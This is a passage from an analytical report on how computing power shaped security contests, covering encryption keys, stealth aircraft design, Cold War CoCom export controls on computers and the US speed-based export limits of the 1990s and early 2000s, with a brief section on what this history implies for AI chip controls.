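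Defenders responded with longer keys. Many first applied DES three times with different keys. In 2001, the US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose shortest key has 128 bits. That is 72 bits more than DES, so a search takes 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, times as many trials. At the 1998 machine's rate, it would take about 10²⁰ years. If attackers' search speed doubled every two years, they would need 144 years to make up the difference. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key requires about 40% more arithmetic from the defender but multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸.

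Longer keys don't protect messages encrypted with short keys that an enemy has already recorded, or equipment that nobody has upgraded. Attackers can also steal keys or look for a mathematical shortcut, which quantum computers might provide. In principle, a quantum computer could search 2^k keys in about 2^(k/2) steps, and a defender could cancel that gain by doubling the key length. Some other methods that protect internet traffic would need replacing altogether. Rand reports that a presidential directive of May 2022 called for stronger American encryption standards for this reason.

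### Stealth aircraft

A radar detects an aircraft by the energy it reflects back, so stealth designers choose a shape that reflects most of that energy in other directions. Improvements in stealth help the defender much less than improvements in encryption do, because a radar's range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects back. To cut the range to a tenth, designers must make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. At that level, a small error in shape can spoil the result, so they need to calculate reflections accurately before they build anything.

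The F-117A, the first operational stealth aircraft, has a body of flat, angled panels. The usual explanation, which Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the aircraft, gave in his memoirs, is that Lockheed's engineers could calculate reflections from flat panels but lacked the computing power for curves. Goodman and colleagues call a version of this story a myth. In their account, the panels suited the frequencies of the radars the aircraft had to avoid, and the B-2 bomber has smoother curves because its designers were concerned with different frequencies.

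Goodman and colleagues interviewed Lockheed's computing staff, but at least one detail in their account must be wrong. They write that engineers designed the F-117A in 1978–80 on an IBM 3090, a machine IBM did not announce until 1985. Rich was also at Lockheed at the time. But Northrop flew a curved stealth aircraft, Tacit Blue, in 1982, so computers of that period did not rule out curves for a team with a different method. Most likely, limited computing did shape Lockheed's aircraft, through the particular program its engineers had, but did not determine what every stealth aircraft had to look like.

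Later projects used more computing power. Goodman and colleagues give speeds in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the unit American export rules used at the time.

| Aircraft | Machine, according to Goodman and colleagues | Speed (MTOPS) | Smallest machine that might have sufficed (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117A | IBM 3090 (date doubtful) | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for the B-2's role | IBM 3090 | 189 | 189 |
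| F-22 | Cray Y-MP | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate for the Joint Advanced Strike Technology programme | Intel Paragon | 4,864 | 3,485 |

The minimum in the last column rises more than 4,000-fold in about 16 years, while a doubling every two years would make computing only about 250 times cheaper over that time. These minimums are engineers' estimates, which Goodman and colleagues admit may be rather subjective. They also contradict themselves on the F-22, writing first that the old IBM could probably have done the job and then that nobody could design such an aircraft without a high-performance computer. Still, a rise makes sense, because the F-22 had to outfight other aircraft and hide from a wider variety of radars, whereas the F-117A operated like a light bomber. Each new aim required harder calculations, and air defences were improving too.

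Computing was seldom the main obstacle for a state that wanted stealth aircraft. Goodman and colleagues thought that advanced composite materials would give such states more trouble, and that much of the pressure to use the fastest machine came from wanting to avoid paying engineers to wait for results. But radar operators also gain from fast computers, which can pick out weaker reflections. Neither side can make the other's task astronomically harder with trivial effort, as users of AES can, so a lead in computing can keep its value even as both sides improve. The same was broadly true of the guided weapons that the United States used to try to offset larger Soviet forces.

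### Where AI fits

One AI model can serve all these purposes, so the computing needed depends on the use. The argument for treating AI as a threshold technology starts from a specific dangerous ability, such as guiding an inexperienced person through producing a pathogen. Some amount of training is enough to give a model that ability, the cost of that training falls every year, and a group that steals the model's weights doesn't have to do the training. If nuclear weapon design is a good precedent, denying chips can delay such an ability but can't prevent it.

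The nuclear precedent is also partly reassuring. Few states built bombs even after any desktop computer could handle the calculations, because most lacked the uranium or plutonium, or didn't want a bomb. Making a pathogen still requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill. But breaking into computer networks requires little beyond computers, so attackers will face far fewer obstacles once a capable model is cheap.

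Defenders can also use computing against network intrusion, as they can against code-breaking. A software company can run the same model on its own program and repair the flaws before release. Since a program contains a finite number of flaws, a defender who searches first and thoroughly might come out ahead as computing gets cheaper. But the defender has no equivalent of adding a bit to a key. A company that doubles its search may find only a few more flaws, while an attacker needs just one that everyone missed or that a hospital hasn't yet repaired. Rand expects AI to strengthen attackers, partly by letting them sustain intrusions for longer. She wrote before the release of GPT-4 and describes a mechanism without measuring its effect, so her article doesn't settle which side gains more.

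Military intelligence is the best example of a competitive use of AI. Rand's example is the search for mobile missile launchers, which some nuclear states rely on to survive a first strike. If one state's software gets better at finding launchers in large amounts of data than its rival is at hiding them, the rival's deterrent weakens, however good both sides' computers are. More chips let a state train stronger models and run more copies at once. Rand cautions that practical obstacles may keep such a search from working well, but a state that believes its rival can find its launchers may take dangerous precautions anyway.

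In this kind of contest, a 37-fold handicap lasts as long as the weaker state cannot get better chips. This is a stronger argument for denying chips than any from the history of nuclear weapon design, but it assumes that more computing keeps bringing a useful military advantage. In warhead design it eventually stopped doing so, because a state with a reliable bomb gains little deterrence from a more refined one. Nobody has yet shown whether the military uses of AI have a similar limit.

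## Withholding computers from the Soviet Union

In the 1970s, American defence planners sought to make up for a shortage of tanks with better electronics. William Perry, who ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, recalled in *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers. The American response became known as the offset strategy. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, traces it to a planning programme of 1973–74, which identified satellite positioning, sensors and guided weapons as ways to make a smaller force more effective.

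### Accuracy in place of numbers

Greater accuracy can greatly reduce the number of weapons needed to destroy a target. Suppose shots scatter randomly around a target with a typical miss distance of s, and a shot destroys the target if it lands within a much smaller distance r. Each shot's chance of success is then roughly r²/2s². Cutting the miss distance to a tenth makes each shot about a hundred times as likely to succeed. Achieving the same improvement with a bigger explosion would take about a thousand times as much explosive, because the blast radius grows only with the cube root of the charge. But a weapon that corrects its own aim needs a computer small enough to fit inside it and tough enough to survive the flight.

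Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on attacking in waves, so that fresh units could advance through any gap the first wave opened. Assault Breaker, a demonstration programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. An airborne radar would track columns of vehicles, computers would turn the tracks into target coordinates, and missiles would release guided bomblets over them. According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons were expected to be as accurate at their maximum range as they were against targets in plain sight.

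Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, writes that the Soviet military simulated Assault Breaker in a 1979 wargame and concluded that its own strategy for Europe would be useless if the system worked as advertised. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, said that new non-nuclear weapons could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, quotes him as adding that this would bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction. Soviet officers had a theory of this change before the Americans did. In a CSBA foreword, the head of a Pentagon research office later recalled that his staff noticed how worried the Soviets were and recommended investing more in such weapons, partly to worry them more.

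Ogarkov was blunter in private. In 1983 he told the American journalist Leslie Gelb, who published his recollection of the conversation in 1992, that modern military power depended on computers and that the Soviet Union did not even have one in every office of its defence ministry. He said the Soviet Union would "never be able to catch up with you in modern arms" without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

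Gelb wrote nine years after the event, and Ogarkov had a reason to sound alarmed because he was pressing for more money for conventional forces. His superiors demoted him in September 1984. The weapons were also far from ready. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strategy took most of 20 years to produce its gains. Still, demonstrations were enough to change Soviet officers' view of a future war, and Ogarkov blamed the Soviet economy more than any particular American weapon.

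### How CoCom worked

By then, the United States and its allies had spent three decades restricting the Soviet bloc's access to advanced technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom began work in January 1950 and came to include Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, it had no treaty, no power of enforcement and probably no written founding agreement. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reported that its Paris headquarters had no nameplate and no telephone directory entry.

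CoCom kept one list for munitions, another for nuclear materials and a third for industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use products such as computers and jet engines, and it had three grades:

- **Embargoed goods**, which members agreed not to sell to the bloc without CoCom's permission.
- **Goods under quota**, which they could sell up to a set quantity or value.
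- **Goods under surveillance**, which they could sell if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

The number of embargoed items fell from 285 at the start of 1952 to 118 in mid-1958, then settled at around 150.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer had to ask its government to seek an exception, and every CoCom member had to agree. CoCom seldom refused. In 1977 it considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet American exporters accounted for nearly 40% of the requests, largely because they led the market in computers, which made up more than half the value of the exceptions CoCom approved that year.

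These figures make the embargo look weaker than it was, because firms seldom apply for a licence they expect to be refused and can withdraw a request that is going badly. In 1976 CoCom approved sales worth $162 million and rejected sales worth $24 million, but exporters withdrew requests worth another $187 million. A few very large deals probably explain the 1976 withdrawals, since the total was only $9 million the next year.

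The unanimity rule also made it hard to take anything off the list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 report by an expert panel, argued that adding an item should require unanimous consent but removing one should not. A single objection could preserve a control that other members thought pointless and might therefore enforce half-heartedly.

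Commercial rivalry made it harder to withhold computers from the Soviet Union. In July 1978, President Carter denied the American firm Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

The strictness of the controls varied with relations between the blocs. In March 1974, during détente, the Nixon administration raised the speed above which computers needed special licences and strengthened post-sale safeguards. Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union could scale down a machine on the spot if it had more computing power than the contract allowed. A panel led by J. Fred Bucy argued in 1976 that know-how mattered more than machines, because Soviet engineers who ran advanced equipment for long enough might learn to design and build their own. After the Soviet invasion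 of Afghanistan, CoCom adopted a policy of granting the Soviet Union no exceptions. Its members later settled a ten-year dispute over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones.

### Copying, buying and smuggling

In 1970, Soviet planners called for a 260% increase in computer production over five years, which Leese says the country's small industry could never have achieved. The industry's main programme was Ryad, a family of mainframes that the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360. IBM had introduced the 360 in 1964 as a range of machines that could all run the same programs. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, Moscow hoped that copying it would save time and money and allow the use of the large stock of existing IBM software.

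The date of the Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers is disputed. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, says that a senior official leaked the decision in about 1964, whereas the official history put it in December 1969. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes a 1966 planning report that already praised the IBM series. Six governments signed an agreement to cooperate in 1969, so that date probably marks the end of the process. Soviet planners had therefore chosen to copy IBM before détente made Western machines easier to buy.

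Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow were to build models running at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations per second. A CIA assessment from the 1970s found the programme, known as Ryad, at least three years behind schedule. The computers eventually reached production. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the IBM series, backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic importance. Soviet-bloc engineers also copied smaller machines from the American company DEC, including the PDP-11 and later the VAX.

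A country that only copies foreign computers will have designs that lag by at least the time its engineers need to obtain a machine, work out its design and start producing their own version. Copying faster shortens this lag but can't put the country ahead. If price-performance doubles every two years, a five-year lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 6, and a ten-year lag by a factor of 32.

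Estimates made at the time fell within about that range. A National Research Council committee under Seymour Goodman judged in 1988 that the Soviet Union was roughly five to ten years behind in many computer technologies. A 1985 CIA study, cited in Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry, *Chip War* (2022), found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola microprocessors appeared about five years after the originals. Ogarkov was more pessimistic about weapons, telling Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two.

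Soviet organisations also bought Western computers. Time reported that Aeroflot, the national airline, paid about $5 million each for two American Univacs in 1975 to handle international reservations. Soviet organisations turned to the intelligence services for goods they could not buy openly. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a programme directed by the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons research and production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* says the commission drew up vast "shopping lists" of Western technology. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer secretly working for French intelligence, revealed the KGB's targets in 1981.

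Smugglers often shipped computers through third countries. In late 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a DEC VAX computer that a dealer had routed through South Africa. The National Academies panel called surveillance of such exports the weakest link in the system. Few CoCom members checked on Western buyers before or after a sale. Some neutral governments agreed to stop the re-export of CoCom members' goods, but most would not restrict equivalent products that their own companies made. Smugglers of AI chips use similar routes today.

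The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, from the same 1987 report, attributes a high proportion of the Soviet Union's successful and significant acquisitions to espionage, which export controls cannot prevent even with better licensing.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools and the computers that controlled them. Submarines are easier to hear if their propellers are rough or badly shaped. To cut a propeller's large curved blades precisely, a milling machine has to move along several axes at once, coordinated by a computer. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* records that in April 1981 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, obtained four such machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could control nine axes at once. Toshiba Machine of Japan built them,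 and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. To get an export licence, Toshiba Machine described them as a simpler model that CoCom allowed.

In 1985, an employee of a Japanese trading firm wrote to CoCom about the sale, and the affair became public in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. A Japanese court gave two Toshiba Machine executives suspended prison sentences and fined the company two million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the contract's value. Japan later prosecuted other exporters, but the fines stayed small. The National Academies list a 1989 case in which a court fined the manufacturer Daikin two million yen for selling a controlled chemical to the Soviet Union without approval.

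The US Congress wanted heavier penalties. Toshiba owned only 50.1% of Toshiba Machine, according to MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal*, but many members of Congress also held the parent responsible. For three years, the trade act of 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred both firms and their parents from US government contracts. The act also set sanctions of two to five years, according to the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations*, for foreign firms whose future breaches of CoCom controls substantially enhanced Soviet-bloc capabilities in fields such as submarine warfare.

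It is uncertain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Its submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and the navy had other sources of help. John Walker, a retired US Navy warrant officer arrested in 1985, had been selling it secrets for well over a decade. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an intelligence officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and on ways to detect them. Public claims about the damage therefore came partly from people who wanted more spending. The case is much better evidence of poor enforcement than of help to the Soviet navy, since officials in an allied country had licensed a nine-axis machine as a much simpler one.

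### What caused the lag

The embargo may explain why the Soviet Union was behind in computing for most of the time that CoCom existed, but this is hard to test. CoCom started work when there were hardly any computers in the world, so there is no earlier period without controls to compare with.

Much of the Soviet Union's trouble with computing had domestic causes unrelated to Western export controls. The historian Benjamin Peters, on whose work Leese draws, describes ministries that competed instead of sharing data and machines. The Soviet military built separate, unconnected computer networks for air defence, missile defence and space surveillance. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who directed a defence ministry computing centre, proposed that the military share its systems with civilian economic planners. He lost his post and his party membership.

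The 1987 National Academies panel thought that the lack of a robust commercial sector put the Soviet Union at a "fundamental disadvantage" in innovation, but that Soviet engineers still met their military objectives because the state gave weapons projects the best people and resources. That approach worked for a few thousand missiles but much less well for semiconductors, where sales to ordinary customers pay for the next factory. Miller likewise attributes the Soviet chip industry's weakness to its dependence on military buyers, political interference, and the lack of an international network of suppliers.

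That last point partly supports the opposite view, since CoCom was one reason Soviet chipmakers lacked foreign suppliers. Controls probably had more effect on manufacturing equipment than on finished computers. Engineers could learn a stolen chip's design by taking it apart, but they still needed pure materials and precise machinery to mass-produce it. Goodman's committee thought that by 1988 the lag was large enough for diverted Western production technology to help Soviet industry "tremendously". If that is right, withholding the technology must have held Soviet industry back somewhat.

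Controls loosened during détente in the 1970s, which allows a rough test of whether they were the main cause of the Soviet lag. If they were, the lag should have shrunk noticeably. A 1973 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that purchases, illegal transfers and industrial espionage had narrowed the gap. But Ryad fell years behind schedule in the same period, even though its engineers had IBM's design to follow. Leese argues that Soviet planners cut back their own development because the West seemed willing to sell. If so, easier trade helped them in the short run but made them more vulnerable when Western governments tightened controls again after 1979.

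Central planning and the decision to copy were probably the main causes of the lag, while controls made it longer and more expensive to escape. How much longer is unknown. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the 1987 report, calls the intelligence on Soviet acquisitions and technical progress "incomplete and fragmentary", even though its panel had seen classified material. The people arguing about controls also had interests at stake. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a press report on the Goodman committee's study, notes that many American technology executives thought the rules favoured foreign competitors.

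### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Cheap computers became impractical to control well before the Cold War ended. The 1987 National Academies panel reached this conclusion about some classes of personal computers and memory chips, because manufacturers made and sold them in such large volumes. American law required the Commerce Department to lift controls on goods that were available abroad, but its office had completed only 20 assessments in four years, and three of those led to preliminary decisions to lift controls. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reported that CoCom's members had agreed to control fewer items and police the rest more strictly.

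The National Academies published *Finding Common Ground* in 1991, as Eastern Europe was turning away from communism. Its computer subpanel, which did not necessarily speak for the main panel, called the controls on high-performance computers "rigorous and cumbersome" and suggested a procedure for removing them from some classes of product.

CoCom disbanded on 31 March 1994, but its members kept many of their national controls, and the United States went on limiting exports by computer speed. In July 1996 the former members and other states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes CoCom as a template for the later export control regimes, and Wassenaar's lists resemble CoCom's. But Wassenaar does not name target countries. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, which other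 members cannot veto, and shares some information about them. If one member refuses a dual-use sale, another can approve an essentially identical one and tell the others afterwards.

Changes to the lists still require consensus. Russia can therefore block new controls on technology that other members want to keep from it.

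## Export limits set by computer speed, 1990s to 2006

From the early 1990s, the United States and its allies rated each computer's speed with a single figure and generally required a licence to sell machines above a set limit to countries of concern. Such a limit is simple to apply but becomes outdated as ordinary computers get faster. If their speed doubles every d years and a government sets the limit at m times their current speed, they will reach it after d × log₂ m years. With a doubling every two years, a limit at four times the speed of ordinary computers lasts four years. The government must then raise the limit or require licences to export ordinary computers.

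### How officials counted speed

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they used a list of the ten or so fastest machines. According to Goodman and colleagues, manufacturers thought the decisions were arbitrary because the governments had not published the terms, and rapid technical change was also undermining the arrangement. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Within two years the workstation maker Silicon Graphics was building machines above that limit, and one of its employees challenged President Clinton about the limit when he visited the company.

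MTOPS is the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), a measure that CoCom adopted in June 1990. The calculation starts with the theoretical performance (TP) of each processor, which is the most operations it could complete per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers. It then adds up the processors from the fastest to the slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C reduces the speed counted for a processor, because processors lose time when they work together. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2006) version of the formula, C is 0.75 for processors that share one memory. For processors with separate memories, it falls in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of processors grows, and it falls further if the links between them are slow.

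A machine with 16 processors that share memory, each rated at 500 MTOPS, has a CTP of 500 + 15 × 0.75 × 500, or 6,125 MTOPS. Adding four more processors raises it to 7,625. Under the rules of 1996, a civilian buyer in China could import the smaller machine without a licence but not the larger one. CTP is a theoretical maximum, so two machines with the same CTP may run a given program at very different speeds.

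### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted every country into one of four tiers for computer exports. The limits for each tier appear in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002.

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Buyers there could have computers of any speed.
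- Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and much of Latin America. Sales above 10,000 MTOPS needed a licence.
- Tier 3 included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and much of the Middle East. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for armed forces and weapons programmes.
- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, to which the United States allowed almost no sales.

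Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this was especially hard in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

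### A limit between two bounds

The 1996 limits drew heavily on the study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers rest on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers, and slower ones can solve them badly or not at all.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to make use of such computers.
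3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

Without important uses and capable adversaries, a government has no reason to control computers. Without controllable machines, it has no means of doing so.

To turn the premises into a number, Goodman and colleagues looked for two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the best machines that governments cannot realistically keep from a determined buyer. It depends on how many units manufacturers have sold, how small and easy to upgrade the machines are, and how many dealers handle them. They estimated this bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

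The upper bound is the speed required by the least demanding military use above the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues found a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, starting at about 10,000, included military weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles. In 1995 officials could therefore choose any limit between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, depending on how cautious they wanted to be.

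GAO summarised the study as finding that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffectual. This matches the study's forecast for 1997, but its estimate for 1995 was lower. The study forecast that machines that could not be effectively controlled would be fast enough for the uses at 7,000 MTOPS by 1997, and for those at 10,000 by 2000. Officials could keep basing the limit on more demanding uses, but each time they would give up on controlling the less demanding ones. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses were already possible on machines that could not be effectively controlled, or soon would be. They called this a conjecture, since they had only about three months for the study, and they recommended a review at least once a year.

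Goodman, Wolcott and Homer were less confident about controls in the sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that limits on hardware were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military uses for fast computers, but had increasing difficulty finding one that mattered greatly, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that enforceable limits on computing would seriously hold back. When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the study, it noted that dealers were selling new and used high-performance computers by mail order.

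### What GAO found missing

GAO agreed that computers were advancing fast, but found no evidence in the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues that control was impossible. They had argued that sellers lose track of machines after selling enough of them, but their figures for "enough" ranged from 200 to several thousand, and they did not estimate the cost of keeping track. Their brief covered countries of concern, but they examined only American military uses because the government had not systematically collected data on other countries' uses.

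Officials then raised the limits without assessing the threat themselves. Scientists at the Department of Energy had gathered information on how other countries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but according to the Commerce Department this information played no part in the decision. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, only computers above 4,000 MTOPS could be controlled. The Department of Energy finished its own assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if all nuclear tests stopped.

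GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed partly about what "available" meant. GAO asked whether a Tier 3 country could get a comparable machine from a foreign seller without restrictions, and found that it generally could not. American companies dominated the market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and one Energy official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce dismissed GAO's test as a Cold War concept that made little sense in open global markets.

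Commerce had a point, because an American computer that reaches Russia through a dealer is as useful there as a Japanese one. But the strength of this argument depends on how many computers leak this way, which the Stanford study had assumed without measuring. Commerce also told GAO that research showed computing power to be secondary for many military uses, but when asked for evidence, it could cite only the Stanford study. Two years later, GAO complained that the government had still not clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

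### The machines at Sarov and Changsha

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, describes two cases that brought computer export controls to wider attention in 1997. In one, after the United States had several times refused to approve computer exports to Russia for nuclear purposes, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers (17 by GAO's count). It installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory in the town of Sarov where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiations it accepted their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

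The other machine, made by Sun Microsystems, turned up at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a licence. It went back to the United States in November 1997.

These cases are mixed evidence on whether fast computers could be controlled. American officials found out about both sales and recovered the machine from Changsha, which would have been much harder with a mass-market product. But they found out only after delivery, and the 1996 rules relied on sellers to identify the buyers who had the most reason to lie.

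That November, Congress tightened the rules through the annual defence authorisation act. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the President had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months.

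Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but Energy Department scientists told GAO that owners could easily hide what it was doing. China allowed no inspections at all until 1998. By January 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the inspection backlog had reached about 700, including computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the level Congress had chosen in 1997.

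### From 195 to 190,000

The government raised its limits repeatedly, at first every few years and then every few months.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 for supercomputers | New technology had undermined the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 for supercomputers | Faster machines and a drive to increase exports; Japan would not go to 2,000 |
| January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Officials expected machines of 7,000 to be widely available within two years |
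| July 1999 (announced) | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Officials considered machines at the old limits too widely available to control |
| March 2000 | Tier 2: 33,000. Tier 3: 20,000 civilian | Continuing technical progress |
| October 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 | Continuing technical progress |
| January 2001 | Tier 2: merged into Tier 1, no limit. Tier 3: 85,000 | Rapid technical progress |
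| March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips |
| December 2003 | General limit: raised from 28,000 to 190,000 | Wassenaar's members had revised their list a year earlier |

The official explanations for the later changes were brief. In March 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited continuing advances in the computer industry, and an October rule with the same title repeated the phrase. The bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited rapid advances, as did the bureau a year later (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002).

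McLoughlin and Fergusson relay a more specific reason for the 2002 change. A single Itanium chip had a CTP of 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reportedly reached 190,000. The CTP formula gives only about 158,000 for 32 such chips sharing memory, so officials may have been allowing for faster versions.

After March 2002, Tier 3 buyers could have computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, but anything above 28,000 was still on the control list and needed an exception with conditions attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the last change in the table, which ended this arrangement on 10 December 2003. From then on, computers up to 190,000 MTOPS needed no licence for any destination except countries under embargo or sanctions.

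Faster chips account for only part of the rise. Between January 1996 and March 2000, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 doubled about every two and three-quarter years, which was slower than the growth Goodman and colleagues had predicted for uncontrollable machines. Over the next two years it rose from 20,000 to 190,000, doubling about every seven months, which was faster than any processor was improving. Manufacturers were putting more processors into each server, and officials were losing confidence in the measure. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would support ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

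### Clusters of ordinary machines

A buyer who could not import a fast computer could import several slower ones and connect them in a cluster. Each machine in a cluster works on part of a problem and exchanges results with the others over a network. Export rules applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could stay within the limit on every purchase and still build a cluster far more powerful than the limit allowed for a single computer.

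GAO's December 2000 report *Export Controls* concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective because people could build clusters from readily available parts that exceeded the limit. The limit for countries of concern was then 28,000 MTOPS, and such clusters had reached up to 70,000. Two years earlier, GAO had criticised the government for claiming without evidence that computers could not be controlled. Clusters provided some of that evidence, but they did not show that the 1996 decision had been well founded when officials made it.

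Upgrades offered another way around the rules. *Concerns Over High Performance* describes a Defense Department warning that a buyer could give notice of a computer below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS each, which would require no notice. The rules forbade exporters to supply parts they knew would take a machine over the limit, but a dealer might well not know. When GAO asked in 1998, government agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer this way.

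A cluster can only partly replace a supercomputer. It works well for searching for an encryption key, but in a simulation of a warhead or the weather, processors on a slow network spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Export limits could still deny a buyer the machines best suited to such simulations, but the buyer could often compensate by using more processors and accepting longer run times.

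### Industry and its critics

Computer companies argued that strict limits would hand sales to foreign competitors. In McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the companies also argued that the armed forces had come to rely on commercial technology, and that export sales paid for the research behind the next generation of it. A company that lost those sales might therefore lose its technical lead, which would harm the armed forces too.

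Critics replied that the United States should not equip its possible enemies. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, was among the best-known critics outside government. Jon Kyl told the Senate in 2001 that "nations which threaten our security interests should not be armed by the United States".

The trade figures do not support industry's claim of serious harm. In 2004 American companies sold China $780 million of computers and components, about 3% of all US exports of these goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to only about $35 million in fiscal 2004. These figures exclude sales that companies never attempted because of the rules, but by 2004 the limit was so high that it could have affected few sales. In the 1990s, GAO had found hardly any foreign companies ready to take the business.

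In 1996 the critics had the better case for keeping the fastest machines from China, because China had nuclear test data to use with them and its own best computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS. By 2000 industry had the stronger argument about the limits then in force, which it opposed, because a buyer with enough ordinary processors no longer needed a supercomputer manufacturer from any country. Neither side had good evidence of how much foreign weapons programmes had gained from American machines.

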